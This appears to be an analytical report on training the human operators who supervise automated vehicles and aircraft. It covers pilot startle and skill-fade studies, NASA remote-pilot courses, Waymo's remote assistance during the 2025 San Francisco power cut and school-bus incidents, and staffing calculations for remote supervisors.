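The COOL routine seems to have distracted some pilots. When the cargo slid back, the nose pitched up violently and the pilot had to push it down at once. Of the eight COOL pilots with usable recordings, five began calling out readings before they had recovered. One took a deep breath and reported that the nose was more than 30 degrees up while the aircraft was still stalling. The researchers had told everyone beforehand that flying the aircraft came first.

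They suggest adding "fly" as the first step, which fits the lesson from Air France 447 about having a safe first action. The routine may suit remote assistants better than pilots, because they have time to breathe and look around when the car has already stopped. For a safety driver with two seconds to brake, the other four steps aren't useful until the car is under control.

A larger trial shows that airlines could fit such training into their schedules. The Dutch aerospace centre NLR and the airline KLM developed a technique for EASA and tested it on 40 KLM pilots in a session that used the time and simulators available for ordinary recurrent training. Landman and colleagues report that pilots rated the technique 8.3 out of 10. However, the pilots concentrated on performing the steps, as instructed, so the trial doesn't show that they would make better decisions. *Airline Pilots’ Perceived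 Operational Benefit of a Startle and Surprise* also mentions anecdotal reports that pilots don't use these methods in full on real flights. Companies should keep the technique short and run unannounced exercises to check whether trainees still use it.

### Which skills fade

An experiment with 16 active Boeing 747-400 pilots suggests that flying by hand may not be the skill most at risk from automation, although airlines often respond to concerns about automation by asking pilots to practice it more. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 flying hours each, mostly in highly automated aircraft. They flew a NASA simulator with different amounts of automation, beside a copilot who carried out tasks on request but offered no advice, which is closer to flying an air taxi alone than to normal airline work.

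Only two of the 16 pilots said they ever practised flying without the autopilot or the guidance bars, but the group could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft reasonably well. They had more trouble with the mental tasks that the computers normally handle. Without the flight computer, seven of the 16 misjudged or missed the point where they should have abandoned the approach, and only one completed the exercise without a significant navigation error.

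The researchers also disabled the system that announces instrument failures and introduced three such failures. When one altimeter began to lag, all 16 pilots said something was wrong, but only 11 visibly checked another altimeter, and 12 strayed more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude. When every airspeed display began to give wrong readings, 15 pilots slowed down until the stall warning went off. Eight pilots set it off at least four times, and one of them 13 times.

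These pilots had noticed the problem, so the vigilance training discussed earlier would not have been enough. They needed practice at working out which instrument to trust. Those who said they sometimes practised puzzling indications in recurrent training did no better, possibly because they had practised only a few familiar ones.

Pilots whose thoughts wandered more during the session had more trouble with the false airspeed. The correlation was strong, at 0.76, but it came from only 16 people and doesn't show that wandering caused the difficulty. If it did, following along with the automation would be an easy way to keep these skills. For example, an air-taxi pilot could estimate the remaining battery charge at each stage before looking at the display, and a remote assistant could predict the car's next move before approving it.

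The experiment doesn't directly show that skills faded, because nobody had tested the same pilots years earlier. Some may never have been good at diagnosis. But an older experiment found the same pattern in pilots who had not flown for four months. They kept their handling skills but lost much of their ability to remember procedures, keep track of position and recognise abnormal situations.

#### How long the training lasts

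The trials of varied practice, COOL and developing stalls all tested pilots on the day of training, so they can't show whether the benefit would last until the next check in six months or a year. The four-month result is a reason to doubt that it would, since diagnosis is among the skills that fade fastest.

Short, frequent sessions therefore seem better than one long session a year, though none of these trials compared the two. Pilots don't need an expensive simulator to practice diagnosis. They could spend ten minutes a month working through conflicting instrument readings on a tablet, and use the moving simulator for emergencies that also require handling the aircraft. A company could test the schedule by giving half its operators four short sessions and the other half one long session of the same total length, then surprising both groups with a new fault six months later.

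### NASA's powered-lift studies

Air-taxi pilots also have to learn controls that do different things at different speeds. NASA examined this in two simulator studies, Automation Enabled Pilot 1 and 2 (AEP-1 and AEP-2). AEP-1 introduced methods for evaluating these aircraft, and AEP-2 focused on the change from forward flight to landing. *Training the Powered-Lift Evaluation Pilot*, by Haworth, Feary and colleagues, describes how instructors prepared the pilots for AEP-2.

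The simulated aircraft had eight lifting rotors and a propeller at the back. Below about 20 knots, the rotors provided most of the lift. Somewhere between 90 and 120 knots, the rotors stopped and the wing provided all the lift. The controls also changed. Pushing the right stick sideways set the angle of bank in forward flight, but in a hover it could set the aircraft's sideways speed. Some changes happened at different speeds depending on whether the aircraft was accelerating or slowing down.

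The pilots received a flight manual in advance and then a classroom briefing adapted to their background in aeroplanes or helicopters. In the first simulator, they practised moving to the centre of a helipad, then flew faster and went through the transitions in both directions. After some free practice, they flew approaches at 6 and 12 degrees, some with low cloud and other traffic. They then moved to a larger simulator with much more motion. To turn the nose, they used pedals in the first simulator and twisted the right stick in the larger one.

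#### Trouble in the transition to landing

NASA compared three levels of automation for slowing an aircraft. In the most automated version, the pilot pressed a button at the right moment and the aircraft slowed to a hover over the chosen point. The middle version automatically slowed the aircraft by 2.5 knots per second. In the third version, the pilot slowed and positioned the aircraft by hand.

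Pilots had more difficulty with the manual version. Many kept flying fast for as long as possible, because flying on the wing uses less battery power than hovering, and then tried to stop and touch down at the last moment. The team called this the "bird-on-the-wire" method. It made an accurate landing difficult, though Haworth and colleagues don't report how far off the pilots landed.

The pilots had a sensible reason for saving energy, but they left themselves very little time for the hardest part of the flight. Slowing from 90 knots to a hover at 2.5 knots per second takes 36 seconds. A pilot who starts slowing later has less time to handle all the changes in lift and controls, close to the ground.

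Conversion training should therefore teach pilots when to begin slowing down and when to go around, as well as how to move the controls. It should also cover what to do if the automatic slowing fails halfway. An instructor could switch it off at 70 knots in one session and 25 in the next, with a different wind each time.

A pilot who has learned to use pedals in a simulator may reach for them under stress in an aircraft that has none. A company that uses a cheaper training device with different controls should therefore finish the emergency training on controls that match the aircraft.

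Haworth and colleagues take the pilots' progress in a single day as evidence that the training worked well, and the pilots rated it highly. But the pilots were experienced, some were test pilots, and there was no comparison group. The instructors also kept the wind moderate and limited practice so that the pilots would not be fully used to the conditions before the main study. This is reasonable for evaluating an aircraft, but a company preparing pilots to carry passengers should keep training them until they can land accurately in difficult wind, with and without the automation.

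### Taking over a car, on board or remotely

A safety driver's response is usually simpler than a pilot's, since braking is often enough. Surprise is therefore less likely to lead to the wrong action, but even a short delay can cause a crash. In the test-track experiments described earlier, a driver who reacted in 1.5 seconds could have stopped about 7 metres short of the object. At 70 km/h, hesitating for another half-second would add almost 10 metres to the stopping distance.

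Predictability is a particular risk in emergency drills. Uber's trainees presumably expected the dummies on its closed track to step out. A better exercise would have the dummy step out unexpectedly during a session on parking or a new display. On some runs the car should stop by itself, so the driver has to judge whether to intervene. On others it should steer towards a barrier, because a driver who has practised only braking may be slow to steer.

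Surprise could delay a remote driver's response more than the data link does. At 10 mph, the two-second delay that surprise and distraction caused in the airline pilots would add about 9 metres of travel, compared with about 2 metres for a half-second link delay. The added distance is probably shorter for a remote driver who is already watching the road, who should react faster than a pilot who was looking away during an unfamiliar stall. Still, a company that spends heavily to cut a tenth of a second from its link delay should also measure how long its drivers hesitate.

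Delay can also make a correct response look wrong. A remote driver who turns the wheel and sees no change may turn it further, then have to steer back when the picture catches up. The varied-practice results suggest training with delays that change during the session, including a sudden increase and a frozen picture, instead of a steady delay that the driver can learn to anticipate. Training should teach drivers to stop whenever the car's response no longer matches the command.

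This inference from pilots to drivers would be easy to test. A company could train half its remote drivers with a constant delay and half with a varying delay that has the same average. Some weeks later, drivers from both groups could move a car through an unfamiliar junction on a closed site. The company would increase the delay without warning and measure how far the car then travels before the driver stops it.

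## Records from robotaxi services in operation

Service records show how people respond to real emergencies rather than ones arranged by researchers, but companies hold most of the data and choose what to publish. The public record is mostly about Waymo, which has had to answer questions from city, state and federal officials. This doesn't show that Waymo's remote staff are worse than other companies', since smaller companies have had fewer chances to fail in public.

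### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went out across a large area. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes the software sends a remote assistant a request to confirm that the car can cross, and the car waits for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment, and that they had worked in smaller outages.

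In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) described the day hour by hour:

- From noon, some signals were dark, but the cars crossed them without notable trouble.
- At about 3 pm, the company began returning cars to the depot because its own buildings were losing power.
- At about 5 pm, confirmation requests rose well above the usual volume and answers slowed down.
- At about 5:55 pm, it suspended rides and hurried to park the cars or bring them back.
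- The next day, it resumed service except where the power was still out.

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which, by the commission's definition, the car could not proceed without outside help. Some accounts, including the one by the county transportation authority (SFCTA), mistakenly give 1,593 as the number of cars, almost twice the actual number.

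The count is a rough measure of the harm. It includes cars held up by ordinary congestion, and Waymo says that only an expert review of each stop could show whether the car needed help. It also leaves out waits of less than two minutes, even though these can block several streams of traffic at a busy junction.

More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving itself away, so most of the stopped cars were able to drive and needed only an answer. The fleet crossed over 7,000 dark traffic signals that day. Waymo told KQED that its roadside staff or tow trucks retrieved 62 cars and that first responders moved two (*Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?*, 2026). Waymo's figure covers only the cases it knows about, and the city's emergency management director, Mary Ellen Carroll, described responders moving many more, according to The Voice of San Francisco, a local news site.

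SFCTA reports that stopped Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them the substation fire that had caused the power cut.

#### The emergency line

City dispatchers called Waymo's first-responder line 31 times. One dispatcher stayed on the line for 53 minutes, mostly on hold, according to a city spokesperson quoted in Futurism's *Beta Tested*. The mayor eventually contacted Waymo's chief executive directly and got through almost at once. California's 30-second answering rule took effect the following July.

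Waymo told the city that the surge in requests from cars had also slowed its answers to the hotline. The 31 calls were little work by comparison. At five minutes each (an invented figure), they would have taken about two and a half hours of staff time over the whole evening. A few people reserved for the hotline could probably have handled the dispatchers' calls, even with the cars still queuing. Training hotline staff is useful only if the company keeps them on the hotline when the cars' queue gets long.

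Patrick Rabbitt, deputy chief of operations at the fire department, told the hearing that even when remote staff answered, they sometimes couldn't move a stalled car, so firefighters had to do it. Hotline staff should learn to recognise quickly when they can't move a car and tell the crew, because a crew that expects it to move will waste time waiting.

#### Five hours of warning

The first traffic signals failed about five hours before the requests overwhelmed the remote staff, and Waymo then took almost another hour to suspend rides. At a city hearing in March, Waymo's managers said they hadn't suspended rides sooner because their protocol was to get passengers to their destinations rather than cancel trips, and because the power company's estimates of when power would return had been too optimistic.

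The first reason is sound for trips already under way, since leaving passengers on a dark street could be worse than a slow ride, but it is a weaker reason to keep accepting new trips. The second is a common problem in emergencies and easy to reproduce in a drill. An instructor could give a shift manager a growing queue and repeated promises from the utility company that power will return within the hour, then see when the manager stops new trips.

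This decision needs its own training because an individual assistant is badly placed to make it. Each assistant sees one dark junction at a time, and each request looks reasonable, so only someone watching the whole queue can see the common cause.

#### What Waymo changed

Waymo now has an alert that goes off when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. The company can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests. At the March hearing, Waymo said it had increased training for the people who answer the emergency line, created a system for prioritizing problems, and improved staffing for major incidents. It could not say how many extra staff it had hired.

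The first two changes are the most convincing because they address the cause of the backlog, but they apply only to dark signals. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Philip Koopman, who studies autonomous vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, said regulators should require proof that companies can handle an earthquake. An earthquake could block roads and damage the phone network as well as the lights, and marking a region as blacked out would do little about the roads or the phone network.

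Photographs of the power cut also showed robotaxis blocking one another. Smith points out that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if remote assistance treats each car separately. Even a correct instruction to the fourth car in a line doesn't help while the first is still waiting. Staff therefore need a map of the jam and practice at finding the car that is holding up the rest.

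### How many remote staff an emergency needs

A simple formula shows why the queue grew so fast:

Staff kept busy = vehicles × requests per vehicle per hour × hours per request

The figures in this example are invented, because no company publishes its own. Suppose a company runs 1,000 cars. On an ordinary evening, each car asks for help once every two hours and each request takes one minute, which keeps 1,000 × 0.5 × 1/60, or about 8, staff busy. In a power cut, each car asks once every ten minutes of driving and each request takes three minutes, because the scenes are harder to read. This keeps 1,000 × 6 × 3/60, or 300, staff busy. Requests are 12 times as frequent and take three times as long, so the workload is 36 times as large.

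Suppose also that the company has 40 assistants on duty, five times what it needs on an ordinary evening. At three minutes per request, they can answer 800 requests an hour. A waiting car sends no new requests, so the queue stops growing once each car gets an answer every 75 minutes. Each car then spends 10 of those minutes driving, 3 getting help and 62 waiting, so about 830 of the 1,000 cars are waiting at any moment.

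| Invented case, 1,000 cars | Driving time between requests | Time per request | Staff needed to keep up | Cars waiting with 40 staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary evening | 2 hours | 1 minute | 8 | Almost none |
| Power cut | 10 minutes | 3 minutes | 300 | 830 |
| Power cut, faster staff | 10 minutes | 2 minutes | 200 | 760 |
| Power cut, fewer requests | 1 hour | 3 minutes | 50 | 160 |
| Power cut, faster staff and fewer requests | 1 hour | 2 minutes | 33 | Almost none |

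Training that makes staff a third faster hardly helps in the full power cut, because 760 cars are still waiting. If better software has already reduced the number of requests, staff with the same training clear the queue. A company should work out whether its staff could keep up with the requests before deciding that they need better training.

Triage, or dealing with the most urgent requests first, makes the less urgent cars wait instead of the urgent ones. Suppose all 1,000 cars ask for help at about the same time, and 50 of them are blocking an ambulance or a fire station. Forty assistants who can pick out those 50 will clear them in about six minutes. If they take requests in order of arrival, some of the urgent cars will wait more than an hour. Sorting is worth the effort because the 40 assistants could spend five seconds on each request and finish in about two minutes.

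But if 500 of the cars are in dangerous places, the last of them will wait more than half an hour, however well the staff choose which to help first. Triage training works as long as the staff have the capacity to handle all the urgent cases. Beyond that, the company needs more staff, fewer requests or fewer cars on the road.

Real requests arrive in bunches, so a centre needs spare staff even on a quiet evening. Waymo told the Senate that its software resolves most requests before a person responds, according to Particle News' *Waymo Discloses Overseas Support for US Robotaxis, Says Humans Don’t Drive*. So the calculation should count only the requests that staff handle, and a company would have to check whether the share handled by staff rises in an emergency, when the software has less confidence in its decisions.

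Waymo's director of product management, Chinmay Jain, told the hearing that the company analyses demand and can add assistants as needed. How quickly it can add them matters, because in the invented power cut a reserve team that took an hour to log in would be too late to prevent most of the damage.

### Cars that misread a scene

The power cut overwhelmed people who mostly had easy questions to answer. Other records from 2025 and 2026 concern cars whose software misinterpreted what was in front of them. Whether a remote assistant contributed to these mistakes matters for training.

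| Event | Did the car ask a remote assistant? | What the assistant did |
|---|---|---|
| School bus in Austin, 12 January 2026 | Yes | Gave the wrong answer |
| Other school-bus cases | Not known | Not known |
| Construction zones and closed freeway lanes | No request reported | Not known |
| Police hand signals | Not known | Not known |
| Collision with a child in Santa Monica, 23 January 2026 | No request reported before the collision | Called 911, then directed the car to the kerb |

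#### School buses

US drivers must generally stop for a school bus that is loading or unloading children with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In October 2025, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation after a media report that a Waymo car had driven past such a bus in Atlanta that September. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* estimated that 2,000 vehicles used the same automated system.

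The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) reports that by December, Texas officials had counted at least 19 cases of Waymo robotaxis illegally passing stopped school buses in Austin since the start of the school year. Waymo issued a recall that month, which updated the software of 3,067 vehicles. By January the count was about two dozen, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026). None of these cases involved a collision, and Waymo said it was confident that its cars were safer around school buses than human drivers.

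The most relevant case happened in Austin at about 7:55 am on 12 January. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report, describes it from video evidence. An empty Waymo car approached a school bus from the opposite direction and was the first vehicle to stop. Three other vehicles then passed the bus. The car sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another vehicle passed, and the assistant, who was in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The car then passed the bus, whose stop arms were still out.

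The automation had acted correctly until a person gave it wrong guidance. This weakens the assurance all seven companies gave the Senate that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, said its vehicle would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk". A car can reject a suggestion to drive into a wall that its sensors detect, but it is much less able to recognize bad guidance when it has requested help because it can't resolve the situation itself.

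The NTSB has not yet explained the assistant's error. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the office of Senator Edward J. Markey, raises the questions of whether the assistant had a US driving licence and whether a slow connection had delivered an outdated picture. Neither seems a likely explanation. The assistant worked in Michigan, where Waymo's connection is faster than at its centres abroad, and the bus kept its stop arms out throughout, so even a picture half a second old would have shown them extended.

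The other traffic may be a better explanation. Four vehicles had driven past the bus by the time the assistant answered, and people often judge a scene by what other drivers do. A small or partly hidden image of the bus could also explain the answer. A trainer could test both explanations by showing assistants recordings of buses at different distances, with and without traffic passing them. The exercise should include pictures in which nobody could tell whether the signals are active, so that assistants practise keeping the car still and asking for a better view.

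More cases followed. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* describes one on 25 March. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006, covering 2,895 vehicles, to examine whether the December recall worked. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, an entry in a register compiled from press reports, states that most of the reported incidents happened after 17 November 2025, the date by which Waymo said it had fully installed the new software.

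The new software didn't eliminate the problem, but it may have reduced it. Waymo finished installing the software about three months into the school year, nearly a year before the query. Even if the monthly number of incidents had then fallen by half, most of the total could still have come after the installation.

#### Construction zones, closed lanes and hand signals

Waymo's freeway recalls, described earlier, follow a similar pattern. *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (Miller, 2026) reports that the June recall came after several cars drove past ramp closures into construction sites. When the problem returned in the autumn, California's DMV called the driverless freeway service an "imminent hazard to public safety" because workers were present in the construction zones (quoted in Rivers).

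The reported details of the freeway incidents include no request for help, as one would expect from a silent failure. A request might not have helped much anyway. At 65 mph, a car covers about 290 metres in ten seconds, so an assistant who needed ten seconds to read the scene would often answer after the car had entered the zone. Slowing down or stopping on the freeway to wait for the answer would also be dangerous. Waymo removed freeways from the design domain, which was a better response than any remote-assistance course could have been.

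The other November recall covered cars that didn't stay stopped for police hand signals. This fault is closer to something a remote assistant could help with, because the car is already stationary. Waymo had fixed it before filing the recall, according to Rivers. It is unclear whether any of the cars contacted a remote assistant before moving. If they did, the training problem would resemble the one in Austin, since an officer's gesture is easy to misread in a small picture and the safe answer is to keep the car stopped.

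The school-bus and construction-zone faults both came back after a software update that should have fixed them. Companies should therefore keep a scenario in training after engineers declare it solved, and tell remote staff about each recall so they watch more closely for the situations it covers.

#### A collision in which the assistant helped

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car travelling at 17 mph in Santa Monica hit a nine-year-old girl who had run into the road from between two stopped vehicles. She fell, got up and walked to the kerb with minor injuries. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a remote assistant in Novi called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb, where it stayed until the police came.

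This is one of the few public records of a remote assistant doing the job well. The order of the steps seems right, since the call for help came before any attempt to clear the road. After the Cruise crash of 2023, any movement following a collision deserves particular care. Here the car's cameras had recorded the girl walking away, but the preliminary report doesn't include what the assistant checked before moving the car or how long each step took, both of which would be useful to a trainer.

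### What companies have disclosed about remote staff

Much of what the public knows about remote staff comes from a Senate inquiry. On 3 February 2026, Senator Markey sent 14 questions to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. At a committee hearing the next day, Waymo revealed that some of its assistants work in the Philippines. Axios reports that the senator published his findings on 31 March and asked NHTSA to investigate. Members of both parties have raised concerns about remote staff, including the Republican representative Buddy Carter.

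#### Numbers and location

Waymo reports having about 70 assistants on duty at one time, which KQED mistakes for the number it employs. The assistants work from centres in Arizona, Michigan and two Philippine cities, and about half are in the Philippines. Waymo was the only one of the seven companies with remote staff abroad.

Markey's office calls overseas assistance a risky practice, citing longer delays, weaker legal control over data and unfamiliarity with US roads. The concern about unfamiliarity is partly justified, because Waymo requires its overseas staff to hold only a local driving licence. But the office describes no incident caused by an overseas assistant, and the one wrong answer on the public record came from an assistant in Michigan. Jain told the San Francisco hearing that the assistants' location had made no difference during the power cut. That is plausible, because a shortage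 of assistants causes the same queue wherever they work.

#### Training

The companies have said much less about training. Waymo lists checks on driving history and criminal records, drug tests, and assessments of colour vision and spatial recognition. These select people for the job but don't teach them to do it. Waymo also says its US-based Event Response Team is certified for harder tasks, such as working with first responders. Its account gives no course length, list of scenarios, pass rate or interval for rechecks, so an outsider can't tell whether the assistant in Novi had ever practised a scenario involving a school bus.

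The former US Navy pilot who wrote the same account rejects a comparison between remote assistance and aircraft dispatch, arguing that dispatchers monitor a whole flight, while Waymo's assistants don't monitor a whole trip. The distinction is accurate but also concerning, because a dispatcher may notice a flight going wrong before the crew reports it.

#### Response times

Most of the published speed figures are for the data link. Average one-way delays ranged from 100 milliseconds to at least 300, and May Mobility's worst case was 500. Aurora and Tesla gave neither an average nor a worst case. The senator's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but it found no equivalent threshold for remote assistance.

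These delays are tiny compared with the time a car may wait for a free assistant. In San Francisco, hundreds of cars would still have stood at junctions for minutes even if the connection had been instantaneous. Waymo wrote in its filing that assistants usually answer "promptly" but gave no number. The average wait, and the longest waits during a surge, would be far more useful to know than the speed of the link.

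#### How often remote staff intervene

All seven companies refused to tell the senator how often their cars need help. Waymo had also withheld the number of stops in the power cut, which its representative called a trade secret at a state hearing in January, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). The company released the number three weeks later but maintained that similar data in its quarterly reports should stay confidential.

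A car that requests help often may be more cautious than one that requests it rarely, so publicly ranking companies by their request rates could push them to remove useful checks. This risk is a reason to interpret the rates carefully, or to give them to regulators in confidence, but a poor reason to withhold them from everyone.

Without those numbers, nobody outside the companies can calculate how reliable remote staff are. If assistants had answered 1,000 questions about school buses and got one wrong, their error rate would be 0.1%. If they had answered only 50, it would be 2%, and the company would need to change the training course at once. The public record contains the one wrong answer but no count of the right ones, because federal files don't record the times an assistant correctly kept a car behind a bus.

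The errors that become public are also a skewed sample. The bus in the January case carried cameras that film vehicles passing its stop arms, which is one reason investigators could reconstruct the event in such detail. An assistant who sends a car past a badly marked trench, or misreads a cyclist's signal, may leave no evidence outside the company unless somebody gets hurt. It is therefore unclear whether problems with school buses are unusually common or are just filmed more often.

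California's new reporting rules will fill only part of the gap. As the California State Assembly describes them, the rules require a report of each "vehicle immobilization", including how long it lasted, whether the car blocked an emergency vehicle and whether several cars stopped at once. But a stop counts only if it happens in a traffic lane and somebody has to retrieve the car or drive it, in person or remotely. At most about 64 of the 1,593 stops during the power cut would have qualified. The rest ended when the car drove itself away, so a report on that evening would omit almost all the cars that had waited for an answer.

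## Remote-pilot training trials and surveys of pilots

Robotaxi companies have said little about how they train remote staff, but NASA has described one of its courses in enough detail for a company to copy. The trainees flew small drones with nobody on board, so an air-taxi company would need to add to the course before using it.

### NASA's course for remote pilots

In *Advancements in Remote Ground Control Station Operator Pilot in Command Training Program*, Revesz, Unverricht and colleagues explain how NASA's Langley Research Center in Virginia trained people to fly drones beyond visual line of sight, where nobody on the team can see the aircraft. The drones had eight rotors, flew at 175 to 380 feet and carried the kind of automation NASA expects in air taxis.

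Until 2023, a safety pilot stood in the field and could take control at any time. When the drones began to fly out of sight, the person at the ground station became the pilot in command, and no one in the field could step in. Robotaxi companies make much the same change when they remove the safety driver.

#### Entry requirements

Trainees needed two earlier NASA qualifications. The first covered controlling a drone from a ground station at the flying site, and the second covered doing so from a remote centre while a safety pilot stayed in the field. Trainees also needed a medical evaluation, training in crew resource management, and knowledge of batteries, airspace limits and flight modes. Only five people met the requirements.

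This sequence lets people make mistakes on real flights while somebody can still correct them. A robotaxi company could do the same by having an experienced colleague approve a new assistant's answers before they reach the car.

Researchers designed the course by interviewing operators, watching them work, and breaking the job into goals and smaller steps. They then built scenarios around those steps. An air-taxi company could do this before it has any incident data, although watching normal work reveals little about failures that have not happened yet.

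#### The four stages

1. Introduction: trainees learned the software, flight planning and crew communication. They had to pass a 40-minute simulator check before moving on.
2. Normal flights: they spent two and a half hours on routes, obstacles, landing sites and flight modes.
3. Emergencies: they faced nine scenarios in random order.
4. Live flights: they controlled a real drone manually, avoided traffic and dealt with an encounter with another drone.

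The first three stages took place in a simulator, in sessions of about four hours. The simulator ran the same kind of autopilot and safety software as the real drone, and an engineer triggered the failures. The team never caused these failures on a live flight.

| Emergency | What the trainee had to do |
|---|---|
| Satellite navigation fails | Track the drone by other means; let it land itself or cut the motors |
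| One data link fails | Switch to the backup link and order the drone home |
| A light aircraft approaches without broadcasting its position | Spot it on a separate traffic display; descend to 200 feet |
| The same, but the drone must land | Send it to the nearest emergency site |
| The drone avoids traffic automatically | Judge whether the manoeuvre is enough; step in if not |
| The drone avoids traffic near the edge of its permitted area | Decide which danger matters more |
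| One motor fails | Identify the failure; return, or cut the motors |
| The battery drains quickly | Find the problem and land in time |
| Both links fail, then traffic appears | Track the drone on the traffic display and keep others informed |

The third and fifth scenarios are the most useful for silent failures. In the third, the trainee's main screen showed nothing wrong, so the trainee could see the aircraft only by checking the second display. In the fifth, the trainee had to judge whether the automation's decision was correct.

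Some of the responses would be unacceptable with passengers on board. For example, cutting the motors makes the drone fall, which may be the safest choice if an empty drone is drifting towards people. NASA kept its drones within two minutes of a landing, which a longer air-taxi route may not allow. A passenger version of the course would need to add cabin emergencies, which the nine scenarios don't include, and harder choices between landing sites.

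#### How instructors signed trainees off

Instructors assessed each trainee's decisions, confidence, radio calls, success in the scenarios and adherence to procedures. A trainee had to be competent in every area. Anyone who handled a scenario badly discussed it with the instructor and tried again, and nobody needed to repeat a scenario more than once. All five trainees passed, and each then flew three or four live operations as pilot in command.

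Grading trainees on confidence is questionable, because an examiner would learn more from their explanations than from how decisive they seem. The instructors noticed that overconfident trainees, often those who had flown most recently, rushed and skipped steps. When these trainees had to explain each step aloud, some showed a shallow or wrong understanding of the system. Less confident trainees responded late and said little to the crew, but improved as they practised explaining the procedures.

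After the simulator training, the team tested trainees on scenarios from the syllabus without telling them the order. This is better than announcing each emergency, but the trainees had already practised every scenario. The experiments on varied practice suggest adding at least one new problem to the test.

#### What the team learned

Instructors found that trainees absorbed less after about four hours. When sessions were two or three weeks apart, trainees often forgot some of the earlier material and had to review it. NASA requires these pilots to stay current on a 90-day cycle, more than four times as long as a three-week gap. Newly learned skills may fade faster than established ones, but a company should test whether its pilots can still handle emergencies after 90 days before adopting that interval.

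Most of the changes the team wants are still proposals, including a longer course, more scenarios, formal training for instructors, and simulator controls that an instructor can use without an engineer in the room.

The results don't show how well the course works. All five trainees passed, but even if 45% of similar trainees would fail, a group of five would all pass about one time in 20. These trainees had earlier training, and there was no comparison group. The team recorded eye movements, mouse clicks and answers about workload and trust, but the paper gives no results from them.

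Revesz and colleagues call for tests before and after training, with a control group, and for measures of how long the skills last. A small company could make a fair comparison by training half its recruits first, testing everyone on a new emergency, and then training the other half, so that everyone still takes the course.

### The remote pilot licence

NASA's qualification applies only to its own operations. ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, has created a remote pilot licence for international flights. Its *Annex 01 Personnel Licensing* (2022) has separate sections on student remote pilots, the licence and instructors. Denis Jauvin of ICAO, quoted in *RPAS Pilot Training and Certification*, said that the remote pilot licence is based on the commercial pilot licence, but with competency-based training and a Class 3 medical certificate, the class that air traffic controllers hold.

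The lower medical standard makes sense because a colleague can take over from a remote pilot who falls ill. Competency-based training suits aircraft that differ widely and change quickly. Under ICAO's *Approval of Amendment 6 to the PANS TRG RPV Licensing* (2018), the training framework is expected to ensure a minimum level of competency, but in practice that minimum depends on how each country's examiners apply it.

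ICAO requires the licence for international flights by remotely piloted aircraft, along with a certificate of airworthiness for the aircraft and a certificate similar to an airline's for the company. According to ICAO's *Paving the way for safe and efficient remotely piloted aircraft systems*, the standards for the company certificate became applicable on 26 November 2026. They cover international operations, so an air taxi that stays within one city will depend mainly on national rules. The commercial licence is also an imperfect model for someone who supervises several aircraft, because a commercial pilot flies only one at a time.

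### One person supervising several aircraft

EHang's ground staff probably have more experience with pilotless passenger flights than anyone else. Besides its flights in Hefei, the company has carried passengers in Mexico, according to BriefGlance's *Wisk Doubles Down on Autonomous Flight, Accelerates Air Taxi Race*. A record of what those staff practised and how often they had to intervene would be more valuable than another simulation.

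Wisk's *Concept of Operations for Uncrewed Urban Air Mobility* (2022), which draws on studies by Boeing and others, proposed redefining the pilot's role as remote supervision. In July 2026, Wisk and NASA announced a test in which one supervisor oversaw three simulated aircraft on routes between two airfields near San Francisco. The supervisors spoke to air traffic controllers, who used their existing tools and procedures. Aerospace America reports that the simulations took four days and included missed approaches, diversions and simultaneous emergencies.

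Wisk (2026) announced that the test had shown that it is feasible for one person to supervise three aircraft. The researchers measured response times, task delays, situation awareness and workload, but the announcement gives no figures for these. AVweb's *Wisk, NASA Test Single Ground Operator for Three Autonomous Aircraft* quotes NASA's more cautious statement that one pilot "could potentially manage multiple aircraft remotely". The most useful figure would be how much longer a supervisor takes to respond to one aircraft while dealing with an emergency on another.

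NASA findings presented in January 2026 suggested that monitoring more than four aircraft could overwhelm one person, according to Aerospace America. The magazine also reports that, in related work, Langley researchers flew five drones at once with a separate supervisor for each, then simulated one supervisor watching several.

#### Why radio calls may matter more than numbers

A fixed limit of three or four aircraft may be too simple. DRONELIFE (2026) reports research from a NASA working group in which communication requirements, rather than the number of drones, had the largest effect on workload and performance. Aptima's *NASA Ames March meeting continues progress to integrate unmanned aircraft systems* (2025) limits this finding to the operations studied.

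A standard queueing formula shows how communication could become the limit:

Average wait = length of a call × share of time busy ÷ (1 − share of time busy)

Suppose that, on average, each aircraft needs a radio exchange every two minutes and each exchange takes 15 seconds. These figures are invented, and the formula assumes that the time between exchanges and the length of each exchange vary at random.

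| Aircraft per supervisor | Share of time on the radio | Average wait for the supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5% | 2 seconds |
| 3 | 37.5% | 9 seconds |
| 4 | 50% | 15 seconds |
| 6 | 75% | 45 seconds |
| 7 | 87.5% | 105 seconds |

The wait grows slowly at first, then very quickly. If digital messages cut each exchange to 5 seconds, the average wait with seven aircraft would fall to about 2 seconds. The staffing calculation for robotaxis gave a similar result.

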